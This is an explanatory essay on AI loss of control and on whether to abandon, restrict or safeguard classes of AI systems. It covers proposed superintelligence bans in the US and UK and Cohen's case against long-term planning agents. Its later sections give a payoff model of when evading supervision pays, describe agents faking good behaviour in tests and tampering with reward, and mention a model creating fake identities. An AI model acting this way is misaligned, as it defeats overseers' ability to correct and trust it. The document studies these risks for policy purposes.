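# Abandon or restrict: what to do if a class of AI systems cannot be kept under control

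## What loss of control means and which choices follow from it

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the wishes of its overseers, who can no longer correct or stop it, or can do so only by making extreme sacrifices. Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good raised this worry when computers were new. The worry has become more practical since companies began selling AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own.

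If there were convincing evidence that every AI system of a certain kind will eventually become uncontrollable, governments and developers could stop building that kind of system, build only versions that lack whatever makes it uncontrollable, or keep building it and rely on safeguards. People who argue over these policies disagree partly about facts and partly about words, because they use "control", "agent" and "the technology" in different senses.

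### Loss of control, misuse and malfunction

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control as a scenario in which one or more general-purpose AI systems (systems that can do many different tasks) operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This definition has unusually broad backing, since the report is a review of the science whose advisory panel includes nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. To escape control, a system needs abilities that could undermine it, such as hiding its activity from monitors or copying itself to other machines. It also needs a tendency to use those abilities to undermine control, and people must have deployed it where it has the opportunity. A customer service chatbot with no access to cloud servers has few such opportunities, however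 capable the model behind it.

The phrase "outside anyone's control" distinguishes loss of control from misuse. A fraudster who has a model write ten thousand scam letters is in control of the model and can stop it. Loss of control also differs from ordinary malfunctions. Lawyers have filed briefs citing court decisions that a model invented, which nobody wanted, but a lawyer can strike the citation. Bengio and colleagues classify loss of control as a malfunction but treat it separately from such reliability failures, because the system undermines the oversight needed to correct the problem. Misuse can also become loss of control if someone instructs a system to break free of all oversight and then can't call it back either.

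Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, reviewed existing definitions of loss of control and found that they differ on whether people can regain control afterwards. The wording in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) reproduces, covers risks from people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Read literally, that includes a failure that engineers repair the next day. Stix and colleagues instead propose three degrees. A "deviation" does some harm and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, and their example is human extinction. Evidence that a class of systems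 leads to bounded loss of control is a weaker reason to abandon that class than evidence that it leads to the strict kind.

Definitions also differ on how capable the system must be. Some authors tie loss of control to superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that if control means setting goals and reaching them, people have long been able to lose some of it to AI far below that level. That may be a fair use of the word, but it covers software that has existed for years, so it is too broad to help anyone decide what to stop building.

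Loss of control can also happen slowly. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) contrasts the older picture of a single threshold that a system crosses with one in which humans gradually lose influence as institutions come to depend on AI. Bengio and colleagues call this gradual form passive loss of control, and use "active" for cases where systems themselves undermine oversight. The choice between abandoning and restricting mainly concerns the active form, since a ban on autonomous systems would do little to stop a ministry from approving whatever a chatbot recommends.

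Control also differs from alignment. An aligned system pursues the objectives its developers intend. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, point out that a perfectly aligned system stays controllable, but that a misaligned one may too if the safety measures around it are good enough. So showing that nobody can align a certain class of systems would not be enough to show that those systems must escape control. That would also require an argument that the safety measures around them must fail.

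### Agents, planners and predictors

A class of AI systems here means all AI systems that share a stated property. People most often blame loss of control on properties related to acting and planning.

An **agent** is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions to reach a goal. Given a bug report, a coding agent reads the code, changes it, runs the tests and tries again if they fail, whereas a chatbot would only explain what the bug might be. Agency comes in degrees. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) describes a scheme by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel that profiles systems by their autonomy, their efficacy, the complexity of their goals and their generality. A law against "agents" would need a cut-off on scales like these, and a system just below the cut-off would differ little from one just above it.

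**Long-horizon planning** means choosing actions now for effects that arrive many steps, days or years later. A purchasing agent that orders extra steel in March because it expects a shortage in September has a planning horizon of six months. This differs from the "time horizon" that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes for new models. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that METR grades a task by how long a human expert would need for it, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds about half the time. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the figure was about five hours of software work. For Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, it was about twelve hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. But a model might complete a task that takes a human twelve hours through a series of short steps, without planning far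 ahead. A rising time horizon is therefore suggestive of long-horizon planning, the property that worries people, but does not measure it.

**Direct action** means acting on the world through software tools, networks, money or machines without a person approving each act. An agent that sends a payment acts directly, but one that drafts the payment and waits for a clerk to press "send" does not. Stix and colleagues separate its two ingredients, affordances (such as a working connection to the bank) and permissions (such as authorisation to pay bills up to a certain sum). An unreleased Anthropic model also acted directly when it created fake identities during a 2026 security test recounted by Fourie.

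A **narrow system** is competent in only one domain. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts protein structures but cannot write an email. A narrow system can still plan. A chess program plans many moves ahead, but it can affect only what is on the board.

A **non-agentic predictor** estimates what is true or likely, and its developers do not train it to bring about any outcome. If asked how likely a dam is to fail within ten years, it would give a probability and do nothing else. Unlike AlphaFold, it could cover every subject. Bengio and colleagues list separating prediction from agency as a research direction, and say the resulting systems could add a layer of oversight over agents that nobody fully trusts. For instance, before an agent takes its next step, a predictor might estimate the chance that the step does harm.

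### Abandon, restrict or continue

Abandonment is a decision that nobody may develop any version of a given class of systems. A fixed-length pause is not abandonment, because it only postpones the choice.

The second policy permits restricted systems, which lack one or more of the properties that supposedly make their class uncontrollable. Examples include narrow systems, non-agentic predictors, and agents that can work only on short tasks.

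The third policy is to continue under safeguards. Developers keep building systems with all the worrying properties, but they test and monitor them, limit their permissions and maintain ways to shut them down.

A restriction differs from a safeguard in what happens when the surrounding measures fail. If monitoring breaks down, a capable agent still has a goal and the means to pursue it, whereas a predictor has no goal to pursue, provided it really is what its builders say. In practice the distinction is not sharp, and "restricted" covers policies of very different strength. A company might ship a capable model with its tools switched off and call it restricted, although an administrator could turn the tools back on in a minute. Conversion, meaning the turning of a restricted system or the knowledge gained in building it into an unrestricted one, takes almost no effort in that case. It would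 take much more if the model had never learned to plan.

None of the three policies eliminates the danger, because somebody may build a banned system in secret or convert a permitted one. Residual risk is the chance of loss of control that remains once a ban or restriction is in force. A fair comparison considers both the residual risk of each policy and what that policy gives up. It is unfair to compare a ban that everyone obeys with safeguards that sometimes fail, or safeguards that never fail with a ban that some people break.

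### What "the technology" covers

"Abandon the technology" can mean giving up one class of systems, such as those that plan over long horizons better than humans can, while keeping chatbots, protein predictors and coding assistants for short tasks. It can also mean giving up all general-purpose AI, including the language models on which today's agents run, but keeping specialized systems such as AlphaFold and chess programs. Or it can mean giving up all AI, including spam filters and web search ranking.

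Many arguments about abandoning AI arise because people switch between different meanings of "AI". One person proposes abandoning AI that nobody can control, meaning superhuman planners. A critic replies that hospitals would lose the software that reads their scans, but that would happen only under a ban on all AI. Someone else shows that narrow medical tools are safe and concludes that abandonment is unnecessary, even though its supporters never proposed abandoning those tools.

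The same policy can count as abandonment or restriction, depending on which class of AI systems is being discussed. A law that forbids long-horizon agents and permits predictors is abandonment if the class is long-horizon agents, because it allows no version of them, but a restriction if the class is general-purpose AI. Two people could both support this law and still argue about whether they favor abandonment or restriction.

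The substantive disagreement is about how broadly to define the class, and people can disagree about this even if they agree on how dangerous agents are. Someone who thinks a few weeks of extra training would turn any capable predictor into an agent has a reason to give up general-purpose AI altogether, because permitted systems could too easily become forbidden ones. They would not have this reason if they thought conversion was hard, slow and easy to notice.

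### A conditional question

The question is which policy would be justified if there were convincing evidence that every system in a class will eventually escape control. Whether such evidence exists is a separate question. A person can consistently believe that it would justify abandoning the class entirely and that nobody has come close to producing it. Another person can think escape is quite likely and still oppose a ban because they believe no government could enforce one.

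Uuk and colleagues examined what evidence exists for loss of control, but did not settle what to do if a class of AI systems cannot be controlled. They graded 19 empirical studies that tested AI systems for eight properties relevant to loss of control, including strategic deception and autonomous replication. Overall, they rated the evidence "weakly plausible", which they say is a grade for its strength and direction, not a probability. They gave no higher grade mostly because the experiments took place in artificial settings, and the systems tested date from mid-2025 or earlier. They also warn that realistic tests of the most dangerous properties may be impossible to run responsibly. If so, anyone who insists on real-world proof before acting may be asking for something that researchers can never safely supply.

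The wording of the condition needs some care as well. "Every system in the class" is a universal claim, and one escaped system does not establish it. "Sooner or later" carries no date. If a class has a constant chance $p$ of producing an escape each year, independently of other years, the chance of at least one escape within $n$ years is

$$1-(1-p)^n,$$

which approaches certainty for any $p$ above zero. With $p$ at 1 per cent, it passes one half after 69 years. With $p$ at one in ten thousand, that takes nearly 7,000 years. Escape is "inevitable" in both cases, and few people would want the same policy for both. Evidence of inevitability would need to come with some idea of when, and of how much damage, before it could decide between the three choices.

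### Where things stand in December 2026

When agents of this kind were hypothetical, giving them up would have meant losing only the research and whatever it might have led to. It would now mean losing more, because companies sell agents that work for hours or days, and their use is widespread. As late as February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged long-term autonomous operation "not yet feasible". In November, METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports from this update that leading models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At OpenAI, agents complete 46 per cent of research tasks of two to four hours without human help, according to company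 figures relayed in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026); some researchers run up coding-agent costs of as much as $23,000 a day.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six current models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard the group would set for an employee.

Abandoning a class of AI systems would now mean withdrawing products as well as forgoing research, and how many products depends on how the class is defined. Judging by Hong's results, a ban on systems that plan over long horizons better than humans can would probably not affect most products sold today. A ban on all agents would remove tools that AI researchers use every day.

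## The case for abandoning such systems altogether

Most people who want to abandon a class of AI systems mean superintelligence, and some would also halt the work that leads up to it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make the best-known case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They hold that if anyone builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", humanity will die out. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, sets out what governments should do if that thesis is true.

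Yudkowsky and Soares begin with the fact that developers don't write a modern model's behaviour line by line. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model scores well, and a model can score well while pursuing something other than what its trainers intended. They compare this to evolution, which shaped people to seek out sugar for its energy but produced people who also enjoy artificial sweeteners. They argue that a superintelligence would pursue whatever odd goals training left in it. People would be in its way, or would be using materials it needed for those goals, and they would lose the conflict because it would be better at planning.

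Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, reaches a similar conclusion from general limits on what people can predict or verify about AI. Andrea Miotti runs ControlAI, a campaign group that has taken the case to lawmakers. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* describes superintelligence as AI "more powerful than any individual, any company, or any nation" and states that no method exists to contain it. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), Miotti urges governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot".

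### The argument as premises

Put as premises, the case runs roughly like this:

1. With present methods, anyone who builds a superintelligence will lose control of it.
2. Nobody can undo that loss.
3. Nobody gets a second attempt.
4. Nobody can learn from tests beforehand whether control will hold.
5. Work on weaker systems brings superintelligence closer.

Irreversible harm does not always rule out a second attempt. Nobody could undo the Chernobyl accident, but engineers studied it and changed how they ran reactors. A second attempt is impossible only if the failure leaves nobody able to apply the lesson, which Stix and colleagues call strict loss of control. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the situation to launching a space probe. Engineers can rehearse on the ground for years, but they can't reach the hardware after launch, and even careful teams have lost probes to small mistakes.

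The claim about testing depends on the difference between systems that could overpower their makers and systems that could not. A weak system may behave well because it can't overpower its makers, so its record is poor evidence of how a stronger system that can would behave. Testing the stronger system directly means taking the risk the test was meant to measure. I expect most of the disagreement to be about this argument.

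If each new model is only slightly more capable than the last, developers may see small failures early and fix them, and there may never be the sharp break between "before" and "after" that Yudkowsky and Soares describe.

Recent evidence supports the premise that weaker systems bring superintelligence closer. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in research and development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026). So today's models are already helping to build their successors, though this evidence doesn't establish how far that process will go.

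### What each conclusion needs

If the evidence showed that every superintelligence escapes human control, whatever method its builders use, a ban on superintelligence would need only one more premise, that nobody can regain control. Another attempt would also fail, and a test could only confirm the existing evidence.

Yudkowsky and Soares make a weaker claim than this, because their thesis covers only present techniques. A company could reply that it has found a new one. To answer, Yudkowsky and Soares would have to add the premises that the company cannot safely test its method and cannot recover if the method fails. If either premise were false, governments could license new methods and learn from the results.

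These arguments do not apply to weaker systems. The case for halting all frontier development, meaning work on the most capable models of the day, needs a further premise, such as that this work brings superintelligence closer. Uncertainty about where the danger begins could also justify a halt. If nobody can tell whether the next model will be uncontrollable, a careful government would stop some way short of that point. A halt based only on this uncertainty could end once somebody learned to locate the threshold. But if weaker models speed up the arrival of the dangerous one, locating the threshold would not be enough to justify ending the halt.

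In Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, Tamlyn Hunt, a scholar at the University of California, Santa Barbara, argues that safety research can offer only probabilistic protection, that a superintelligence would exploit any gap, and that the promise of a solution therefore encourages companies to keep building. Hunt wants a global pause on frontier development while people debate what to do. Yampolskiy, whose work Hunt relies on, told Hunt that safety research might raise the chance of controllable AI from 1 per cent to perhaps 2. Hunt thought a rise from one in a trillion to two in a trillion more likely. Neither estimate comes with a calculation. Doubling a 1 per cent chance would be worth a great deal if somebody will build superintelligence regardless, but much less if a ban would hold.

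### Conditional and permanent bans

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a Statement on Superintelligence. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the political strategist Steve Bannon among the signatories. The Statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that should not be lifted without "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and, in the fuller wording given in the encyclopedia article *Superintelligence ban*, "strong public buy-in".

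The ban can be lifted only if there is both a scientific consensus that superintelligence will be developed safely and public support for developing it. The public could therefore refuse a superintelligence that nearly every scientist considered safe. The scientific condition would not be met if scientists agreed that a safe method exists but expected some company to skip it. The Statement does not specify who would judge whether a consensus exists or how much dissent would block one.

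The Statement's ban has no end date, unlike a fixed-length pause, so it amounts to abandonment until the evidence and public opinion change. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas want a permanent ban instead. A later Congress could repeal any such law, so "permanent" here means that the law would set no conditions for ending the ban.

The choice between a conditional and a permanent ban depends on which methods the evidence covers. If it covers only present methods, as Yudkowsky and Soares's thesis does, a conditional ban fits better, since a permanent one would also forbid a method that answered their objections. If no method could ever work, scientists would never reach the required consensus, and the conditional ban would last as long as the permanent one. Unlike a permanent ban, though, a conditional ban would give companies a reason to fund research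 on control, but also to keep their chips and staff ready and to press scientists to declare the problem solved.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence in September 2026. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the ban covers any system that meets either of two definitions. The first is a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and the second is one that could devise a way to wipe out humanity, or to strip people of their power, and then put it into effect. A system that was mediocre at most things but extremely good at hacking and biology could meet the second definition without meeting the first.

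A one-page summary from earlier that month, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, was broader, covering systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of tasks and systems that "can easily be modified" to do so. It is unclear whether the bill as introduced kept the modification clause. Without it, a company could leave out a last round of training and call the result legal. But "easily" has no fixed meaning. If somebody published a cheap way to make ordinary models far more capable, a lawful model could become unlawful without any change to the model itself.

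Alongside the permanent ban, the bill would pause work on advanced AI, which the sponsors define as systems trained with at least $10^{25}$ computing operations. Stan reports that the pause would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

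The sponsors present the pause partly as a way to hold companies to their word. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, they recall that Meta and OpenAI promised in 2025 to stop development if their systems became too advanced for them to operate safely. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, and companies could face what they call the "corporate death penalty". Some people in the industry still support the bill. In Fortune's *'It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking in a personal capacity, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path.

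### Whether the bill would reach models already on sale

Today's models probably do not count as superintelligence under the definition in the introduced bill. None of the six that Hong tried reached the standard of an employee, so it is hard to argue that they beat humans in most domains. The summary's wording, "match or exceed" across "a broad range", is much easier to satisfy. A prosecutor could plausibly argue that current models satisfy it, especially if they are compared with an ordinary person rather than an expert.

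The bill also bans "superintelligence precursor characteristics", a provision far more likely to apply to current models. The text quoted in Reason covers any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that showed even one of them. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Others include the ability to deceive humans and to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, Roll Call reports.

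Reason, a libertarian magazine, dislikes the bill, but its main criticism is hard to answer. The sponsors said when introducing the bill that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI", so by their own account those models have a trait the bill forbids. A regulator might read "automate" narrowly, to mean running the whole research process without people, but nothing in the quoted wording requires that. Read literally, a bill with superintelligence in its title would ban many of today's most advanced models, and the ban would outlast the pause. To defend that, its supporters have to argue that weaker systems bring superintelligence closer.

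In September, the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January 2027, and the law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026). But bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce theirs. It would then need either President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto, and Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

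Casar has since proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. In the interview where Casar suggested it, released on 11 November and cited by Reason, Casar thought some Republicans might support it. The skinny bill looks more likely to pass than the full ban, but it would still need to define "recursive self-improvement", which the existing bill mentions once without defining.

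### The UK bill

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in the UK parliament on 8 September 2026. ControlAI drafted it with help from a parliamentary lawyer and describes it in *UK ASI Draft Bill* as a first step toward an international agreement. ControlAI's published draft, *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines artificial superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage national security because of its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police. The definition does not mention how intelligent the system is.

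The draft also targets four precursor skills: cyberattack, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technologies. A developer who set out to produce a "material improvement" in one of them would commit the same offence as someone trying to build superintelligence, with a maximum sentence of life in prison. Good intentions would be no defence. Companies could be fined up to £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

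The draft also makes automated AI research an offence, but only where the AI system shapes the objectives or methods and no person has approved them before each material stage. An agent that runs experiments to a plan its supervisors have approved might therefore stay legal, which makes this clause narrower than its American counterpart. The draft has no provision for lifting the ban.

The UK private member's bill to ban superintelligent AI is unlikely to become law. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that such bills, which individual legislators introduce without government backing, very rarely pass. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government does not consider a ban the "right approach", though it is exploring narrower measures on national security.

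### Can anyone define superintelligence well enough to ban it?

According to Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), the House of Lords was told in January 2026 that people still dispute what superintelligence is and whether anyone can achieve it. The draft laws describe it differently. The American bill refers to human performance and the British one to state authorities. A separate amendment, described in ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, refers to systems that can "escape human oversight" and "upend international stability".

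*The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome (a lawyer's take)* is sympathetic to bans but argues that a law forbidding whatever might lead to extinction is useless, because a court can establish the outcome only once it is too late. The lawyer would ban specific precursors with clear thresholds, as nuclear treaties did, and hold developers liable regardless of intent. Both bills list precursors, but their main offences require intent or recklessness.

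An inspector can check whether a training run used $10^{25}$ operations, but that number doesn't measure how dangerous the resulting system is. As training methods improve, developers can get the same abilities from fewer operations, so a fixed threshold would miss more and more dangerous systems while still catching some harmless ones. A definition in terms of disempowering humanity describes the danger exactly but gives inspectors nothing to measure.

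The objection shows that a workable ban has to cover more than the dangerous class, but not that a ban is impossible. It is even weaker if there is convincing evidence that the class cannot be controlled. To show that every system with a certain property escapes control, researchers would first have to specify the property, and lawmakers could start from that definition. The remaining difficulty would be practical, because inspectors might be unable to detect the property in a trained model, even if it is defined precisely enough for a proof.

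### What a ban would give up

Governments also object that a ban would give up the benefits of advanced AI, and the Lords answer mentioned healthcare and climate action. Sobel replied in parliament that AI promises "vast benefits for science, medicine and the UK's prosperity" but that superintelligence is different because nobody would be able to direct it. People could not rely on a system they cannot direct to deliver those benefits.

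This reply is good if the system escapes early. But if it would serve people well for fifty years before escaping, abandoning it would mean losing fifty years of medical benefits, and whether to give those up would depend on how bad and how permanent the escape was. Most people would probably still refuse the bargain if it ended in extinction, though many might accept it if the failure were serious but recoverable.

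A halt to all frontier development gives up much more, because it also stops improvements to models that people can still control. Casar told reporters that the American bill would not pause all AI, and he hoped for "medical breakthroughs". The precursor clause makes that hard to achieve. Much of the knowledge used to design a vaccine also helps someone design a pathogen, so a general model good enough at biology to be useful in medicine could well show the forbidden "uplift". Researchers would keep narrow tools such as AlphaFold but lose the general models that can read the literature, propose an experiment and write the code to analyse it.

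## The case for building only restricted systems

Some people would rather restrict AI than abandon it, partly because halting all frontier development would mean giving up useful general models. They agree that certain systems would escape control. But if one property makes those systems uncontrollable, developers could leave it out and keep building everything else.

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) hold that the property is long-term planning. They would forbid developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and would strictly control the resources for building them. According to the Center for AI Policy, a US policy group that interviewed lead author Michael Cohen, the article defines a long-term planning agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer whichever plan it expects to serve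 a given goal best over a long time horizon.

### Why a long-term planner would gain from escaping control

The argument is clearest for reinforcement learning, a training method in which software receives a numerical reward and learns to act in ways that bring more of it. The people who run the system give the reward and can withhold it. This hardly matters to an agent that plans only a minute ahead, but over ten years somebody may well shut the agent down or start rewarding something else. If the agent could take over the machinery that delivers its reward, it could set the reward to the maximum and keep it there. People would then threaten that arrangement, because they would want to regain control of the machinery.

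An agent might instead pursue whatever people were trying to reward. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an agent could not learn from its observations that this was the real aim. In The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, Cohen and Hutter illustrate the point with a magic box that displays how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. The agent sees the number through a camera and tries to maximise it. Everything in its history fits both the hypothesis that its reward is the number on the box and the hypothesis that its reward is the number the camera sees. A capable agent can test them by putting a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Its reward then matches the number on the paper, so from then on it maximises what the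 camera sees.

Once the camera registers a 1, the agent can't get any more reward per step. It can only make the 1 more secure against asteroids, cosmic rays or "meddling humans". Using more energy always makes the 1 a little more secure, and the agent has no better use for energy. Cohen and Hutter conclude that a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would leave no energy for people to live on.

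That conclusion depends on several assumptions. The agent has to form hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do, and to look for information when doing so is worthwhile. Experiments like the one with the paper have to take little effort. The agent must also be able to beat people in a conflict, and it must not rule out in advance that tampering could benefit it.

The assumption about tampering seems the easiest to doubt. Many people would refuse to spend their lives in a machine that fed them pleasant experiences, and Cohen admits that nobody understands the brain well enough to explain why. If evolution produced creatures that don't simply chase their own reward signal, training might too. Cohen replies that reinforcement learning favours agents that stay open-minded about where reward comes from, because they score better in a complicated world.

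The *Science* article also extends the argument to long-term planners whose goal is something other than reward. An agent with the goal of keeping a factory supplied with steel for ten years would do better if nobody could cancel its orders. This version of the argument doesn't depend on how the agent interprets its reward, but it assumes that the agent has a goal lasting years and that people might interfere with that goal.

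### How far ahead an agent must plan before evasion pays

Suppose an agent earns 1 point a step while people supervise it. If it evades supervision, it earns nothing for 20 steps while it breaks free, and 1.5 points a step afterwards. Let $H$ be the number of steps over which the agent adds up its reward. Staying under supervision earns $H$ points. Evading earns $1.5(H-20)$ points, for any $H$ above 20. Evasion pays when

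$$1.5(H-20) > H, \quad \text{which means} \quad H > 60.$$

Suppose two agents face the same situation and rewards, and differ only in how far ahead they plan. The agent that plans 50 steps ahead would earn 50 points under supervision and 45 by evading it, so it stays under supervision. The agent that plans 100 steps ahead would earn 100 under supervision and 120 by evading it, so it evades.

The example assumes that the agent knows all the payoffs, that evasion always works and that the agent cares only about its total points. It also assumes that every step up to the horizon counts equally and that later steps count for nothing.

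The possibility that evasion fails makes a large difference. Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability $q$, and an agent that fails never earns another point. If $q$ is 0.9, evasion is worthwhile only when the horizon is longer than about 77 steps, and if $q$ is 0.8, only when it is longer than 120. If $q$ is two-thirds or less, evasion is not worthwhile over any horizon. So supervision could deter even an agent that plans very far ahead, provided the agent is not too likely to evade it.

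Greater capability, by contrast, makes evasion worthwhile at shorter horizons. If evasion always succeeds but takes 5 steps instead of 20, it is worthwhile at any horizon above 15. If it takes 20 steps but then earns 15 points a step, it is worthwhile at any horizon above about 21. But if evasion takes 20 steps, an agent that plans 20 or fewer steps ahead would never evade, however large the later reward, because it would count only the loss. A horizon is safe if it is shorter than the time evasion takes, and that time will probably shrink as agents improve.

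### Why the authors don't rely on testing

An engineer would normally settle a question like this with a test. *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from CHAI, the Berkeley research centre where Cohen worked, points out that it is hard to run one without giving the agent a real opportunity to escape. Testers could offer a fake opportunity, but a capable agent may recognise the fake and behave well so that it gets deployed. In the example, an agent with a 100-step horizon that recognised a fake exit would keep earning 1 point a step, just like the harmless agent with a 50-step horizon.

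Cohen expects tricks of this kind to work for a while. Researchers might publish hundreds of papers showing that a technique catches the most advanced agents of their time, and none of that work would apply to the first agent that could tell it was being tested. This makes the claim hard to refute, since Cohen would predict good results from today's agents anyway. But the argument covers only tests of behaviour. If researchers could reliably read an agent's goals from its internal workings, its good behaviour in tests would matter much less.

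Cohen also accepts that some long-term planners would be harmless, and thinks that in theory some would be "magnificent". Nobody knows how to build harmless ones on purpose, so Cohen would forbid capable long-term planners until somebody does. Regulators would list the abilities an agent needs to escape control and estimate how much computing power it takes to train an agent that has them. Cohen calls computing power a crude measure and expects the ban to catch some harmless systems. Systems below the computing threshold would be exempt, as would those that do almost nothing except imitate people.

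### What each restriction removes

Limiting an AI system's **planning horizon** removes its incentive to escape. Cohen has proposed an agent that works in a sealed room with a human operator and cares only about the reward it gets during the current session, which ends when the door opens. The agent might fully understand how its answers could change the outside world, but those changes would come too late to affect its reward. Cohen thinks such an agent could be built, though it would be inconvenient for many businesses because it could not interact quickly with the outside economy.

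Designers of reinforcement learning agents usually set the horizon through a discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1. A reward $t$ steps away counts for $\gamma^t$ of its full value. In the example, evasion would be worthwhile if $\gamma^{20}$ exceeded two-thirds, which happens when $\gamma$ is above about 0.98. An inspector with access to the design could read $\gamma$ directly. For other kinds of agents, *Strategically Linked Decisions in Long-Term Planning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a way to estimate the horizon from the agent's behavior. Researchers stop an agent from taking certain actions, find which of its decisions depend strongly on each other, and measure how far apart in time those decisions are. They demonstrated this by closing roads in a traffic simulator. The result is encouraging, but it does not show that the method would work on an agent with a reason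 to hide how far ahead it plans.

A limit on **direct action** removes the system's means of escape but not its ability to plan. The system may work out a ten-year plan, but a person has to carry it out. *Position* (2025) argues for regulating AI agents according to the sequences of actions they take autonomously, which would make this restriction a matter of degree.

A limit on **generality** removes knowledge and skills. A chess program can't plan around its overseers, however many moves ahead it plans, because nothing in its model of the game represents them.

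Developers can remove one source of an AI system's goals by training it to imitate people instead of rewarding it for results. Cohen argues that a better imitator becomes more like a person, not better than people at reaching goals. An imitator of a human essayist might need superhuman abilities to predict the next sentence, but its essay would be about as good as the human's. Cohen grants that somebody might retrain the imitator to use those hidden abilities for another purpose.

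A model trained to imitate people may also pick up some of their goals. People write to persuade, to sell things or to win office. In 2023 Stuart Russell, a co-author of the *Science* article, told a US Senate subcommittee that it was reasonable to expect a model imitating them to learn to pursue such goals too (*Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*). His example was an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which spent pages urging a journalist to leave his wife. *Superintelligent Agents pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a non-agentic "Scientist AI" that is meant to avoid this problem by estimating what is true rather than imitating people.

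Commercial language models are difficult to classify because developers first train them to predict human text, then use reinforcement learning to improve them. Cohen called the result an "unholy hybrid" and said in the interview that its strength came mostly from imitation. Developers commonly penalise the model for drifting too far from the original predictor. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) warn in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* that this safeguard may fail even when the predictor has learned from people the developers trust. If they are right, a model would not count as a safe imitator just because it started out as one.

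### Tool AI and AI services

The idea of not letting AI act directly is older than today's language models. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, for assuming that advanced AI would have to be an agent. His counterexample, reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps. It scores possible routes and displays the best one, but it does not drive the car, and nothing in its design would lead it to trick a user who prefers another road.

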